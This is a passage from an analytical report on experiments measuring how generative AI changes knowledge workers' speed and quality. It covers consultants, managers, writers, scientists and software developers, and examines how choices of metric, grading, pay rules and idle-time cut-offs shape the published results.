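| Correct recommendations per hour | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Wrong recommendations per hour | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The share of correct answers fell by 19 percentage points, averaged over the two AI groups, and the share of wrong answers more than doubled. The paper's abstract describes people using AI as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the relative drop is about 23%.

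The last two rows of the table show the shares of right and wrong answers divided by the average time. By this measure, AI did not reduce the number of correct recommendations per hour, because the consultants who used it made more mistakes but worked faster. However, the consultants with the overview also produced nearly four times as many wrong recommendations per hour as the control group, which a firm that counted only usable output would miss. A client who acts on a wrong recommendation may lose far more than the consultant's time was worth.

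The overview helped on the shoe task and seems to have hurt here. Perhaps people who had just watched videos on good prompting trusted the answers more, which would fit with how little time they spent. The difference in correctness between the two AI groups could also be chance, since a gap this large would turn up about 8% of the time if the overview made no difference.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary of what AI does well a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that look equally difficult to a consultant may lie on opposite sides, and the consultant can't tell from the model's confident answer which side a task is on. The consultants knew this kind of work well and were free to ignore GPT-4, yet many followed its advice and chose the wrong brand.

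Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately looked for a case that consultants could solve and GPT-4 could not, and adjusted it in advance until it met that description. The 19-point drop on this single case therefore shows that AI can make skilled people worse at a familiar task, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work or the average loss on difficult tasks. The boundary of what AI can do also moves with each new model. GPT-4 from April 2023 is far behind the models in use in December 2026, which may solve this case easily.

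### Documents, data and looking things up

Other experiments with different workers have also found that AI helps with some tasks and not others. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people using AI extracted information from complex documents faster and better than the control group. On a data analysis task, the AI group's work was 12% lower in quality and no faster.

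*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (July 2026) compared three types of task among 128 employees. Those with AI were faster on all three but did worse on the task that involved acquiring knowledge. The study is small, but it shows why timing people as they look things up can mislead, since someone who immediately gets a wrong answer and stops searching will appear efficient. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) mentions the same problem in an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which people who searched with a language model worked faster but relied too much on its incorrect answers.

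In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), university students learned unfamiliar technical material under time pressure, using either a language model or traditional resources. Average performance was higher with the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, by Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, reports two trials of Microsoft's Copilot with a total of 310 people. Participants had to find facts in files, emails and a calendar, catch up on a meeting they had missed, and write marketing copy. Multiple-choice questions tested whether they had found the right information. The Copilot users were faster even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so their speed didn't come only from accepting more wrong answers.

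One difference is that Copilot searched a fixed set of files that contained the answer, which makes errors less likely than when a chatbot answers from what it learned in training. AI is also likely to do less damage when people can recognise a bad answer, which they often can't do when looking up an unfamiliar fact.

### Thirteen models and nine tasks

BCG's consultants all used the same model. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested how the benefit changes as models improve by randomly assigning over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts to one of thirteen models or to a control group. Most came from Prolific, the recruitment site that Noy and Zhang used, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening. Nearly half of those who passed had at least five years' experience in their field. Tasks took 26 minutes on average.

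Merali divided the nine tasks into two types. Five were analytical, such as writing a memo on which of four checkout pages a grocery website should adopt, or responding to a viral video about a skin cream. The other four, which Merali calls "agentic", involved several steps with outside material or software. In one, participants had to make a Gantt chart (a timeline of a project's stages) in a spreadsheet. In another, a manager had to use two long International Monetary Fund reports to rewrite a junior analyst's report on Greece that was full of wrong numbers and looked AI-generated.

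AI raised grades on the analytical tasks by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale. It raised grades on the multi-step tasks by 0.27 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Participants' earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose by $1.58 on the analytical tasks and $0.34 on the multi-step tasks, and the second increase could also be due to chance.

The gain was probably small more because of the website than the models. Participants could only exchange text with the chatbot, so it couldn't search the reports or fill in the spreadsheet. Workers still had to find the relevant pages and build the chart by hand. Merali acknowledges that this may understate what the models could do. The assistants available in December 2026 can open documents, run calculations and operate software, so the small gain from text-only chatbots shouldn't be taken as a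 limit on current tools.

### How the 81% and the 146% come about

Participants got $15 for any submission with a grade of at least 2 out of 7, and another $15 if it earned a 5 or more. Merali's main outcome is

earnings per minute = pay for the task ÷ minutes spent on it

AI raised this by 81% counting base pay alone and by 146% with the bonus included. The same 437 paid submissions also support much smaller estimates.

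| Measure | Control group | AI group | Change in output or pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per task | 26.7 | 25.0 | +7% |
| Base pay per minute, plain average | $0.98 | $1.47 | +50% |
| Base pay per minute, as published | $0.69 | $1.24 | +81% |
| Total pay per minute, plain average | $1.34 | $2.30 | +71% |
| Total pay per minute, as published | $0.73 | $1.79 | +146% |

Two things explain most of the gap between the 7% and the 81%. The larger one is that Merali calculates each person's earnings per minute and then takes the average, which gives great weight to people who finish very quickly. Suppose two workers each take 25 minutes over a $15 task, so each earns $0.60 a minute. If one of them instead takes 5 minutes and the other 45, they earn $3.00 and $0.33 a minute, for an average of $1.67. Average earnings per minute have nearly tripled, although the average time is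 still 25 minutes.

In the experiment, average time fell by only 101 seconds out of 1,600, a statistically insignificant change, while average earnings per minute rose by half. Some people with AI must have finished extremely fast, perhaps because they handed in the chatbot's answer almost unchanged.

The other reason is that Merali, after sensibly adjusting for profession and task, measures the percentage increase against the regression's constant, which is the estimate for one reference combination of profession and task. That constant is $0.69 a minute, well below the control group's actual average of $0.98. The adjusted gain in base pay is $0.56 a minute, which is 81% of the constant but only 57% of the control group's average.

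The bonus accounts for the rest of the increase. It pays $15 for an improvement from 4 to 5 and nothing for an improvement from 5 to 7, so the total depends heavily on how many people cross the threshold for the bonus. If the bonus had been $30 and everyone had done exactly the same work, the published increase would have been about 200% instead of 146%. The 146% therefore measures how much more people earned under Merali's pay rule. Merali also bases a forecast of US growth on the 81%, so the choice of average affects the forecast too.

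### Whether newer models help more

Merali's main estimate is that each year of model progress cuts the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. It comes from fitting a line to the time each person took against the number of months between November 2022 and the release of the model they used. The control group, which had no model, counts as month zero.

Including the control group in this way accounts for part of the line's downward slope. If all thirteen models saved exactly the same amount of time, the line would still slope downwards, because the people without AI would be at month zero with long times and the people with AI would be at later months with shorter times.

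Comparing only the people who had AI avoids this. Merali makes this comparison using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ten times as much compute is associated with about 6% less time, but the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so the data are compatible with no effect. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but that split depends on the uncertain 6% estimate. Similarly, grades on analytical tasks rise with the model's release date when the control group is in the sample, but are flat across levels of compute when it isn't.

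Merali also had graders mark 109 answers that the models wrote to the analytical tasks without human help. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI. But people who worked with a model scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved on the drafts of the weakest models, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but scored well below what the strongest models achieved alone.

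Merali concludes that people can improve text only if it is slightly better than their own, and that they bring much better text down towards their own level. This may be right, but participants may also have asked for less than the models could give. Someone who requests an outline, or pastes in half of the brief, gets a worse answer than someone who gives the model the whole brief. The grades alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, participants gave up money, because submitting the best models' answers unedited would usually have earned the bonus within minutes. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT users scored about the same as raw ChatGPT output.

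An experiment that measured only assisted work would not have shown the improvement in the models' own answers, and a test of the models alone would have greatly overestimated how much these participants gained from a better model.

### What the graders reward

In the brand case, two sets of graders rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct. Using GPT-4 raised these ratings whether or not the recommendation was correct. After adjustment for consultants' backgrounds and baseline scores, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while correct ones written without it averaged 6.

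That comparison is imprecise for wrong answers, because only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand. Those 20 were also probably weaker consultants, whereas the people GPT-4 misled must have included many good ones, who would have written a persuasive memo anyway. Even so, a manager who judged these memos by how well they read would have had little chance of spotting the ones that recommended the wrong brand.

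Originality is also hard to grade because a complete answer gets credit for being thorough and well organised, which GPT-4 is good at. Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited product design students with footwear experience to rate the shoe ideas one at a time, purely for creativity, and AI raised these ratings by 12–14%. When three of the same graders marked complete answers to all 18 questions, the gain was 36–39%, though the comparison isn't exact because the answers covered more than ideas. Spelling and grammar don't explain the gain, because controlling for errors left the main results almost unchanged. The benefit may also depend on how people use the tool. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes an experiment in which using AI as a ghostwriter lowered the quality of work by the more skilled creative workers, who stuck too closely to its draft.

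Some researchers combine quality and time in a single number. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* describes a trial on legal work that measured quality points per minute. OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, raised this by 34% to 140%, depending on the tool and the task. By this measure, a memo that scores 4 after 20 minutes is as productive as one that scores 6 after 30 minutes, though a client might have no use for the first. Lippens and Van der Linden (2026) plan to average speed and quality into one index in *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, a trial they registered at Ghent University in June. They plan to give 307 people near the start of their careers four short tasks with or without OpenAI's o4-mini, then a surprise memory test without AI.

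### Everything in the brief

Most of the tasks in these experiments, like Noy and Zhang's writing tasks, included all the information needed to complete them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, for example, used a business problem that needed no outside context. In one of Merali's tasks, managers had to choose a steel supplier for a $50 million government contract. They received a table of three suppliers' prices, on-time delivery rates and payment terms, and a short list of what the finance team and the chief executive wanted. A participant could paste this into a chatbot and get a sensible memo in a minute. At work, a procurement manager would first have to find the suppliers, find out whether the delivery figures were true and get the finance team to say what it wanted. AI may help with some of that, but an experiment that starts with the finished table can't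 measure it.

AI can do poorly even with a complete brief, though. In the brand case, the files contained all the clues, but GPT-4 missed the key one.

An executive at a large footwear company told Dell'Acqua and colleagues that the shoe task matched the company's own process almost exactly, except that it skipped the step of working out how a new shoe would fit in with the products already on sale. The company in the experiment was fictional and had no existing products.

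## Time spent prompting, checking and editing

People who use a language model do less of the writing or calculating themselves, but they spend time writing prompts, waiting for answers, and reading, checking and editing them. They often prompt again, and sometimes give up and do the work by hand. Most experiments report a single figure for all of this time, so readers can't see how much went on typing and how much on looking for mistakes.

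Task times measured from start to submission already include the participant's prompting and editing. Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on its second text, including everything people did before handing it in. Subtracting prompting time from the published saving would count those minutes twice.

Other costs do escape, as an invented example shows. Someone who would need 40 minutes to write a memo by hand writes it with AI instead:

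| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | 4 |
| Waiting for the model | 1 |
| Reading the draft | 5 |
| Checking the figures | 8 |
| Editing | 6 |
| Prompting again for one section | 3 |
| Redoing a paragraph by hand | 3 |
| Total | 30 |

A worker who finishes a memo in 30 minutes with AI instead of 40 without it saves 10 minutes, or 25%. If the task required no fact-checking, like Noy and Zhang's, the worker would skip eight minutes of checking and the saving would rise to 45%. If researchers counted only the minute the model spent generating text, AI would look 40 times faster. If a colleague later spends 12 minutes correcting the memo, the work takes two minutes longer than it would have without AI, but researchers who stop timing at submission would still record a 25% saving.

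### The break-even rule

Whether AI saves time depends on how often its output is good enough to use. Let *m* be the time it takes to get an output, including writing the prompt and waiting, and *r* the time it takes to read and check it. Let *H* be the time the task takes by hand, and *w* the probability that the output is usable. The worker always spends *m* + *r*, and with probability 1 − *w* has to do the task by hand as well:

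expected time with AI = *m* + *r* + (1 − *w*)*H*

AI saves time if this is less than *H*. Taking *H* away from both sides leaves *m* + *r* − *wH* < 0, which means

*w* > (*m* + *r*) ÷ *H*

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, getting an AI output takes 5 and checking it takes 15. The output then has to be usable in more than a third of cases to save time on average, because 20 ÷ 60 = 1/3.

| Chance that the output is usable | Expected minutes with AI |
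|---|---|
| 20% | 68 |
| 33% | 60 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 80% | 32 |
| 100% | 20 |

If a worker spends 20 minutes prompting and checking, even a perfect model can't get the total time below 20 minutes. The success rate needed to save time also depends on the task. With the same 20 minutes of overhead, no success rate would save time on a job that takes 20 minutes by hand, but a rate above about 8% would on a four-hour job. AI therefore helps most with work that is slow to do and quick to check. A spreadsheet formula that takes a minute to test fits that description, but a summary of ten reports may not, since checking it carefully means reading much of the reports.

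If the first output is bad, the worker can try again. The first 20 minutes are gone either way, so the choice is now between another 20 minutes with some chance of success and 60 minutes by hand. This is the same decision as before, and the second attempt is worth making if its own chance of success is above a third. With two attempts, each with probability *w*, the expected time is

(*m* + *r*) + (1 − *w*)(*m* + *r*) + (1 − *w*)²*H*

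At *w* = 50%, the expected time with a second attempt is 20 + 10 + 15 = 45 minutes, 5 fewer than with one attempt. At *w* = 25%, it is about 69 minutes, compared with 65 with one attempt and 60 by hand, so a second attempt adds to the time already lost by using the AI.

The second attempt may not have the same chance of success as the first, though. The first failure may mean that the task is too hard for the model. If the second attempt succeeds only 20% of the time, the expected time in the 50% case rises to 54 minutes, which is longer than if the worker stops after the first attempt. Alternatively, the worker may now know what to ask for and what to check. If the second attempt again works half the time but takes only 10 minutes to prompt and check, the expected time falls to 40 minutes.

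Workers can often repair an output they reject, but the rule assumes they start over. If a repair takes 30 minutes and starting over takes 60, AI saves time even if every draft needs a repair, because 20 + 30 is less than 60.

It also assumes that the check finds every bad output. Suppose 80% of outputs are usable and the worker spots only three-quarters of the bad ones. The expected time is then 20 + 0.15 × 60 = 29 minutes, less than the 32 minutes with perfect checking, because the worker doesn't redo the work they wrongly accepted. But one memo in 20 goes out wrong. If each of those takes more than about ten hours to fix, the whole time saving is lost.

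### A 90-fold speed-up before and after review

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied this kind of calculation in *GDPval*, using tasks they collected from experienced people in 44 occupations. The full set has 1,320 tasks, with deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and they analysed speed on 220 of them.

The experts who wrote the tasks reported how long each one takes by hand, and other experts reviewed those times, which averaged 404 minutes. Graders from the same occupation then compared a model's output with a human expert's, both unlabeled. According to monitoring software, graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task. *w* is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's output. Nobody in this analysis did a task with a model's help, so the results are estimates of what would happen if people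 worked as the formula describes.

| Model | Output preferred to the expert's | Speed-up, model's running time only | Speed-up, one attempt, then by hand | Speed-up, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A speed-up below 1 means that the work takes longer than it does by hand. With GPT-5, a task takes about 4.5 minutes to run, 109 minutes to review and, because the reviewer rejects 61% of the outputs, an average of 246 minutes to redo. The total is 360 minutes, compared with 404 by hand, so the speed-up is 90-fold if only running time is counted but the actual time saving is 11%. Under the break-even rule, a model saves time only if the reviewer accepts more than about 28% of its outputs, which explains the pattern in the table.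 GPT-4o is far below that threshold and slows people down, while o4-mini is just above it and makes almost no difference.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) claims that frontier models are roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but explains that these figures cover only the models' running time and billing rates, not the oversight, iteration and integration that workplaces need.

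The 1.12 speed-up is probably too low, because a worker needs only a usable output, not one that beats an expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 outputs that lost to the human expert's, and they judged only about 29% to be bad or catastrophic. Counting the rest as usable raises *w* from 39% to about 82%, which cuts the expected time to about 185 minutes and gives a speed-up of about 2.2. The definition of "usable" therefore matters more than the difference between any two models in the table. The analysis also leaves out the time a supervisor would have spent reviewing the human's work, which biases the estimate against AI.

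Other omissions make the estimate too generous. The formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt. GDPval's prompts come with the full context, and when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. An expert who does the task by hand also has to work out the context, but doesn't have to write it all down. If writing it down took 44 minutes, GPT-5's advantage in the one-attempt case would disappear. Models also lost more often on long tasks, which take longest to redo, and the published ratios match a calculation that uses overall averages and so ignores this pattern. About 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and the time estimates don't include the consequences of such mistakes.

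The 1.39 for repeated attempts is the least convincing figure. It matches a calculation that gives every task the same 39% chance of success on every try. Suppose instead that GPT-5 succeeds 70% of the time on half of the tasks and 8% of the time on the other half, which also averages 39%. Someone who kept trying until the output was good enough would need about 160 minutes for one of the easier tasks and over 1,400 for one of the harder ones, an average of nearly 800 minutes. A sensible person would give up on the harder tasks long before 1,400 minutes, but would first have to find out which kind of task they had. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction, since people improve their prompts and check faster as they go.

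Better models raise *w*, but they don't by themselves shorten the review. With 109 minutes of review, even an instant model that always succeeded would make these experts only 3.7 times faster. OpenAI's later *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that graders rated the model's output as good as or better than the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons, and that the model worked more than 11 times as fast as the experts. Putting those figures into the same formula, with about 37 minutes of running time, gives a speed-up of about 1.5. This isn't quite comparable with GPT-5's 1.12, because ties now count as successes. But the speed-up before review fell from 90 to 11 between the two models while the speed-up after review probably rose, so a buyer can learn very little from running time alone.

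### Where the saved writing time went

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, separately timed the parts of one German expert witness's work writing damage reports on medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. He completed three reports with a writing assistant built on a small Llama 3 model and three without it. With the assistant, writing took half as long, searching documents took a third less time, and the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%.

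These minutes are made up, but they fit all four percentages:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60 | 30 |
| Searching documents | 30 | 20 |
| Final review | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The percentages are consistent only if review originally took no more than about 13% of his time, little enough that savings elsewhere could easily outweigh its doubling. With the same changes, someone who spends 40 minutes writing, 20 searching and 40 reviewing would go from 100 minutes to 113, so the 30% saving shouldn't be applied to jobs that involve more checking.

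Sigloch and Benzmüller also left out activities that the assistant doesn't affect, such as inspecting the device, telephoning the people involved and dealing with stakeholders. That is reasonable when testing a writing tool, but if those activities take as long as the desk work, the assistant saves 15% of the time spent on the whole report.

The expert needed more time for review even though the assistant had its own software for catching errors. In tests with planted mistakes, the software caught 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers and 72% of invented statements. Because the expert signs legally binding reports, he had to check for the errors it missed. The study covers six reports by one man who had helped to develop the tool, so the exact percentages don't mean much. It is useful mainly because it shows work moving from writing to reviewing, which a single figure for total time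 would have hidden.

On very short tasks, using an AI tool can take more time than it saves. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, Schmidt and Koch (2026) asked ten people to reply to hateful comments online. Each person answered three comments alone, then the same three with a browser tool that ran on Llama 3.3. Users had to enter the comment and their own ideas, choose a role, a style and a length, and compare three suggested replies. The average time rose 54%, from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes, and nine of the ten took longer.

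The order should have favored the assisted replies, because people had already thought of a reply to each comment. The most likely explanation is that filling in the form and reading three suggestions took longer than writing two or three sentences. If so, *m* + *r* was larger than *H* in the break-even rule, and even perfect suggestions couldn't have saved time. Schmidt and Koch did not time comparing, editing and using the interface separately, so they can't confirm this. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on all five qualities they judged, especially empathy, but the raters agreed so little that the difference is hard to interpret.

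### Interaction cost

Two people can get equally good results from a model with very different amounts of work. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tried to measure this interaction cost. Their score for a session is

productivity = *z*(quality) − *z*(cost)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a session lies above or below the average for that task. A session whose quality is one SD above average, and whose cost is also one SD above average, scores 0, the same as an ordinary session. They define cost in tokens, the chunks of text that models process, which average about three-quarters of an English word:

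cost = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

User tokens stand for the effort of writing prompts, and agent tokens stand for the effort of reading the AI's replies. Agent tokens count half because people read faster than they write. A session with 300 user tokens and 2,000 agent tokens therefore has a weighted total of 1,300.

Imai and colleagues applied the formula to 184 sessions in which people planned trips, analysed tables or summarised research with an agent built on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and to 42 sessions in which people made a chart with GPT-5.1. A language model graded the results, and its grades correlated with human grades at 0.68 to 0.74. Among the travel plans in the top quality group, the number of tokens used per session ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference.

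This doesn't mean that one user worked 70 times as long. A score of 60,324 requires at least that many tokens, or some 45,000 words, and nobody types or carefully reads that much to plan a trip. Much of it must be text that the user pasted in, skimmed or never looked at. The score measures the length of the conversation fairly well, but it barely reflects the time spent checking answers. Someone who reads a 300-word answer and spends an hour verifying it gets the same score as someone who reads it and accepts it. The researchers acknowledge that they don't capture the effort of working out whether an answer is correct.

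Longer conversations went with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. The correlation between conversation length and quality was 0.55 for summaries of research, 0.27 for travel plans, −0.13 for tables and −0.48 for charts. Conversations about charts may have run long because the code kept failing, and those about research summaries because users kept adding studies. Nobody randomised conversation length, so the data can't show whether more prompting would improve a given summary.

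Users' own ratings didn't reliably reflect the effort they had spent either. Among sessions of similar quality, people who made charts were more confident in their work after sessions that took more effort (a correlation of 0.41), perhaps because they felt they had earned it. Only satisfaction with the agent in the other three tasks fell clearly as effort rose. Users' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how productive a session was.

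Imai and colleagues also found that the agent asked questions in 44% of its turns in the most productive quarter of sessions, against 27% in the least productive quarter, and they recommend agents that clarify the request early. But the agent averaged 1.81 questions per session in both groups. The productive sessions were shorter, as expected when a lower cost raises the score, so the same number of questions made up a larger share of the turns. The advice may well be good, but testing it would require an experiment that varies how many questions the agent asks.

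### Logs of people writing

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) collected chat transcripts, which show what people asked for, and records of the text as it developed, which show what they did with the answers. In the first of their two experiments, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, half of them with GPT-5 mini, and the software saved the text every five seconds. The people with AI wrote for 18.6 minutes on average, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes for those without it.

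The time saving was far smaller than the 40% in Noy and Zhang's experiment, even though the model was much newer. Low use doesn't explain this, since 91% of the people who had the AI asked for at least one complete draft. They sent an average of 3.57 messages, and more of these asked for edits than for drafts. Even the half who kept the least AI text spent about three minutes writing prompts, roughly a sixth of the average writing time. The final stories were also much less alike than the model's first drafts, so people must have changed a good deal.

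Pay is one likely reason. Bonuses depended on originality or technical quality, and rushing couldn't raise hourly pay much because the software made everyone write for at least five minutes. A 20-minute limit, with five more minutes for anyone outside the word range, also held down slow writers' times in both groups, which may hide some of the saving. Jo and Raghavan also suggest that reading, judging and revising the model's text took up time.

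In two experiments by Jo and Raghavan, spending more time on prompts did not make texts proportionately more varied. In the first, participants whose bonus depended on originality spent up to 50% longer composing prompts than those whose bonus depended on quality, but their stories were not significantly more varied. In the second, 400 people wrote a short pitch for a camera. The originality group put hardly any more effort into prompting but still produced clearly more varied texts. Jo and Raghavan conclude that most of the variety came from people's own editing.

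*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used keystroke logs to analyse 869 editing sessions containing 236,033 individual edits. Editors worked on the abstracts of 45 computer science papers, either the originals or AI-written versions, and had an incentive to produce abstracts that reviewers would accept.

The researchers grouped keystrokes into bursts because single keystrokes mean little on their own. A new burst begins when the editor pauses for more than two seconds or jumps to another part of the text. The typical burst lasted 16 seconds and the typical pause before one lasted 34 seconds, so people probably spent more of the session looking at the text than changing it. The log can't show whether they spent a pause reading, checking a claim against the paper or dealing with an interruption.

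The AI abstracts had clearer sentences and the human ones were more coherent overall, and both differences remained after an average of about 270 edits per session. Editors tended to improve weak passages and damage strong ones. Random changes would produce some of this pattern, because a passage with an extreme score has more room to move towards the middle. Even so, the results fit Noy and Zhang's finding that editing ChatGPT's text didn't raise its grades. Editing adds to the time a task takes even when it doesn't improve the text.

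Editors with at least a master's degree restructured AI abstracts less when they knew an AI had written them. The share of restructuring fell by 16 percentage points, and the share of simple substitutions rose by 19. Office workers nearly always know which drafts came from AI, so an experiment that hides the source may misrepresent how they edit.

### What idle-time cut-offs do to the clock

Software that logs work has to decide what to do when nothing happens. Most systems use a cut-off, and once the user has been inactive for longer than that, the clock stops. The choice of cut-off can change the result enormously. Take an invented user who does something in the editor at minutes 0, 5, 17, 57 and 60, which leaves gaps of 5, 12, 40 and 3 minutes. A system can drop any gap longer than the cut-off, or count it up to the cut-off and drop the rest:

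| Cut-off | Logged minutes, long gaps dropped | Logged minutes, long gaps counted up to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0 | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 20 | 35 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 60 | 60 |

A log with 20 minutes of activity and a 40-minute gap doesn't show whether the user worked for 20 minutes and spent the gap at lunch, or worked for 60 minutes and spent the gap reading a printed draft.

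Inactivity cut-offs can also bias a comparison between people with AI and people without it. Someone writing without AI types fairly steadily, so their time keeps being recorded. Someone checking a long AI draft may not touch the keyboard for ten minutes, and a short cut-off leaves out much of that time. This makes AI look faster than it is, and the error grows with the amount of checking. Jo and Raghavan's software warned inactive participants and discarded a participant's work after six 30-second periods without mouse or keyboard movement. This keeps people from wandering off, but may also remove a few who stop to think. Becker and colleagues' screen recordings of programmers leave fewer such gaps.

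*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI in real expert work. In November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists wrote a report of about 8,000 words on whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. An assistant built first on Gemini 2.5 Pro and then on Gemini 3 Pro Preview drafted the outline and sections, and the scientists revised them through 104 versions. The study used a cut-off of 15 minutes, and its log shows a total of 46 hours and 33 minutes, with about 5 hours spent on the outline, 34 on the separate sections and 7 on the full report.

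The log contains 1,151 actions, or about one every two and a half minutes, so most of the logged time lies between actions. Buck and colleagues say that the logged time may include some idle time and leaves out work away from the tool, such as proofreading offline. Idle time would overstate the work and the omission understates it, but the size of each error is unknown. The logged time also excludes some work done before and after the sessions. The team had already gathered about 1,660 papers for the assistant to search, and when the scientists finished, most of them thought the report was a solid basis that still needed polishing.

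The scientists kept the substance of 94% of the sentences in the assistant's draft of the report, but 58% of the sentences in the final version had no counterpart in that draft. The checking was worth doing because it led them to remove a claim of "full scientific consensus" that the currents are weakening, and to lower the stated confidence that humans are the cause from medium to low. Someone who only skimmed the draft could have recorded fewer hours and left both mistakes in.

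Buck and colleagues had no control group, so they relied on the participants' estimates that a similar report would normally take 100 to 200 hours or more. Compared with the 46.5 hours logged, that is a speed-up of roughly two to four times. In the same survey, 31% of the scientists put the speed-up at more than ten times, which would mean more than 465 hours without AI. These answers are hard to reconcile, and the scientists who gave them are also among the paper's authors.

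## Experiments on software developers' own tasks

Nobody could check the climate scientists' estimate of how long their report would have taken without AI. The evaluation group METR has compared such estimates with recorded times. In its first experiment, in early 2025, developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but Becker and colleagues found that their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. When METR began a second experiment in August 2025, more developers were refusing to work without AI, even on half of their tasks, and METR (2026) calls the resulting data unreliable.

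### Forecasting before the coin flip

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who knew their code very well. They had worked on their projects, which were large open-source programs, for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up anything longer than about two hours. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it, and then a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They did the tasks in any order, sent the code through the project's normal review, and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

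The forecast without AI serves as a measure of how hard the task is. Developers made it before the coin flip, so the result of the flip can't have influenced it. The analysis fits this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1. A β of about 0.174 means 19% more time. Logarithms also keep a few very long tasks from dominating the result.

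Adjusting for task difficulty substantially reduces the estimated slowdown. In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that group, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other group. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, close to the regression estimate of 1.19.

### Nineteen percent slower

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it only just excludes zero. AI slowed down three-quarters of the developers. Becker and colleagues calculated the result in several other ways, and all of them showed a slowdown. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the developers' own time reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

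The measured slowdown is the effect of having access to AI tools, because developers could choose not to use them. In the recordings, they prompted no model in about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 tasks where it was prohibited. Dividing the effect (on the log scale) by the difference in usage would give a slowdown of about 25% for tasks on which developers prompted a model. That figure doesn't account for AI autocomplete, which they used on most of the tasks where it was allowed.

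### What the developers believed

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for better predictions.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
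| Measured | +19% |

On a task that would take 100 minutes by hand, the developers took 119 minutes with AI but believed they had taken 80. Their belief that AI saved them time had barely changed after several months of experience.

A developer does each task only once, so they can judge AI's effect only by imagining how long the task would have taken otherwise. Developers predicted task times fairly well, with forecasts that correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. They had some idea of which tasks suited the tool but were wrong about how much it helped overall.

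The developers may have judged time partly by effort. Some said working with AI felt easier, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Someone might reasonably accept a slower tool that is less tiring, but a worker's sense of having saved time is weak evidence that they did.

### Where the time went

To see what developers were doing, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. They then dropped recordings with technical faults, rule-breaking or a large mismatch with the reported time, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

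With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, plus time writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often. On a 119-minute task, reviewing and waiting alone take about 15 minutes, so AI saves time overall only if it shortens other work by more than that.

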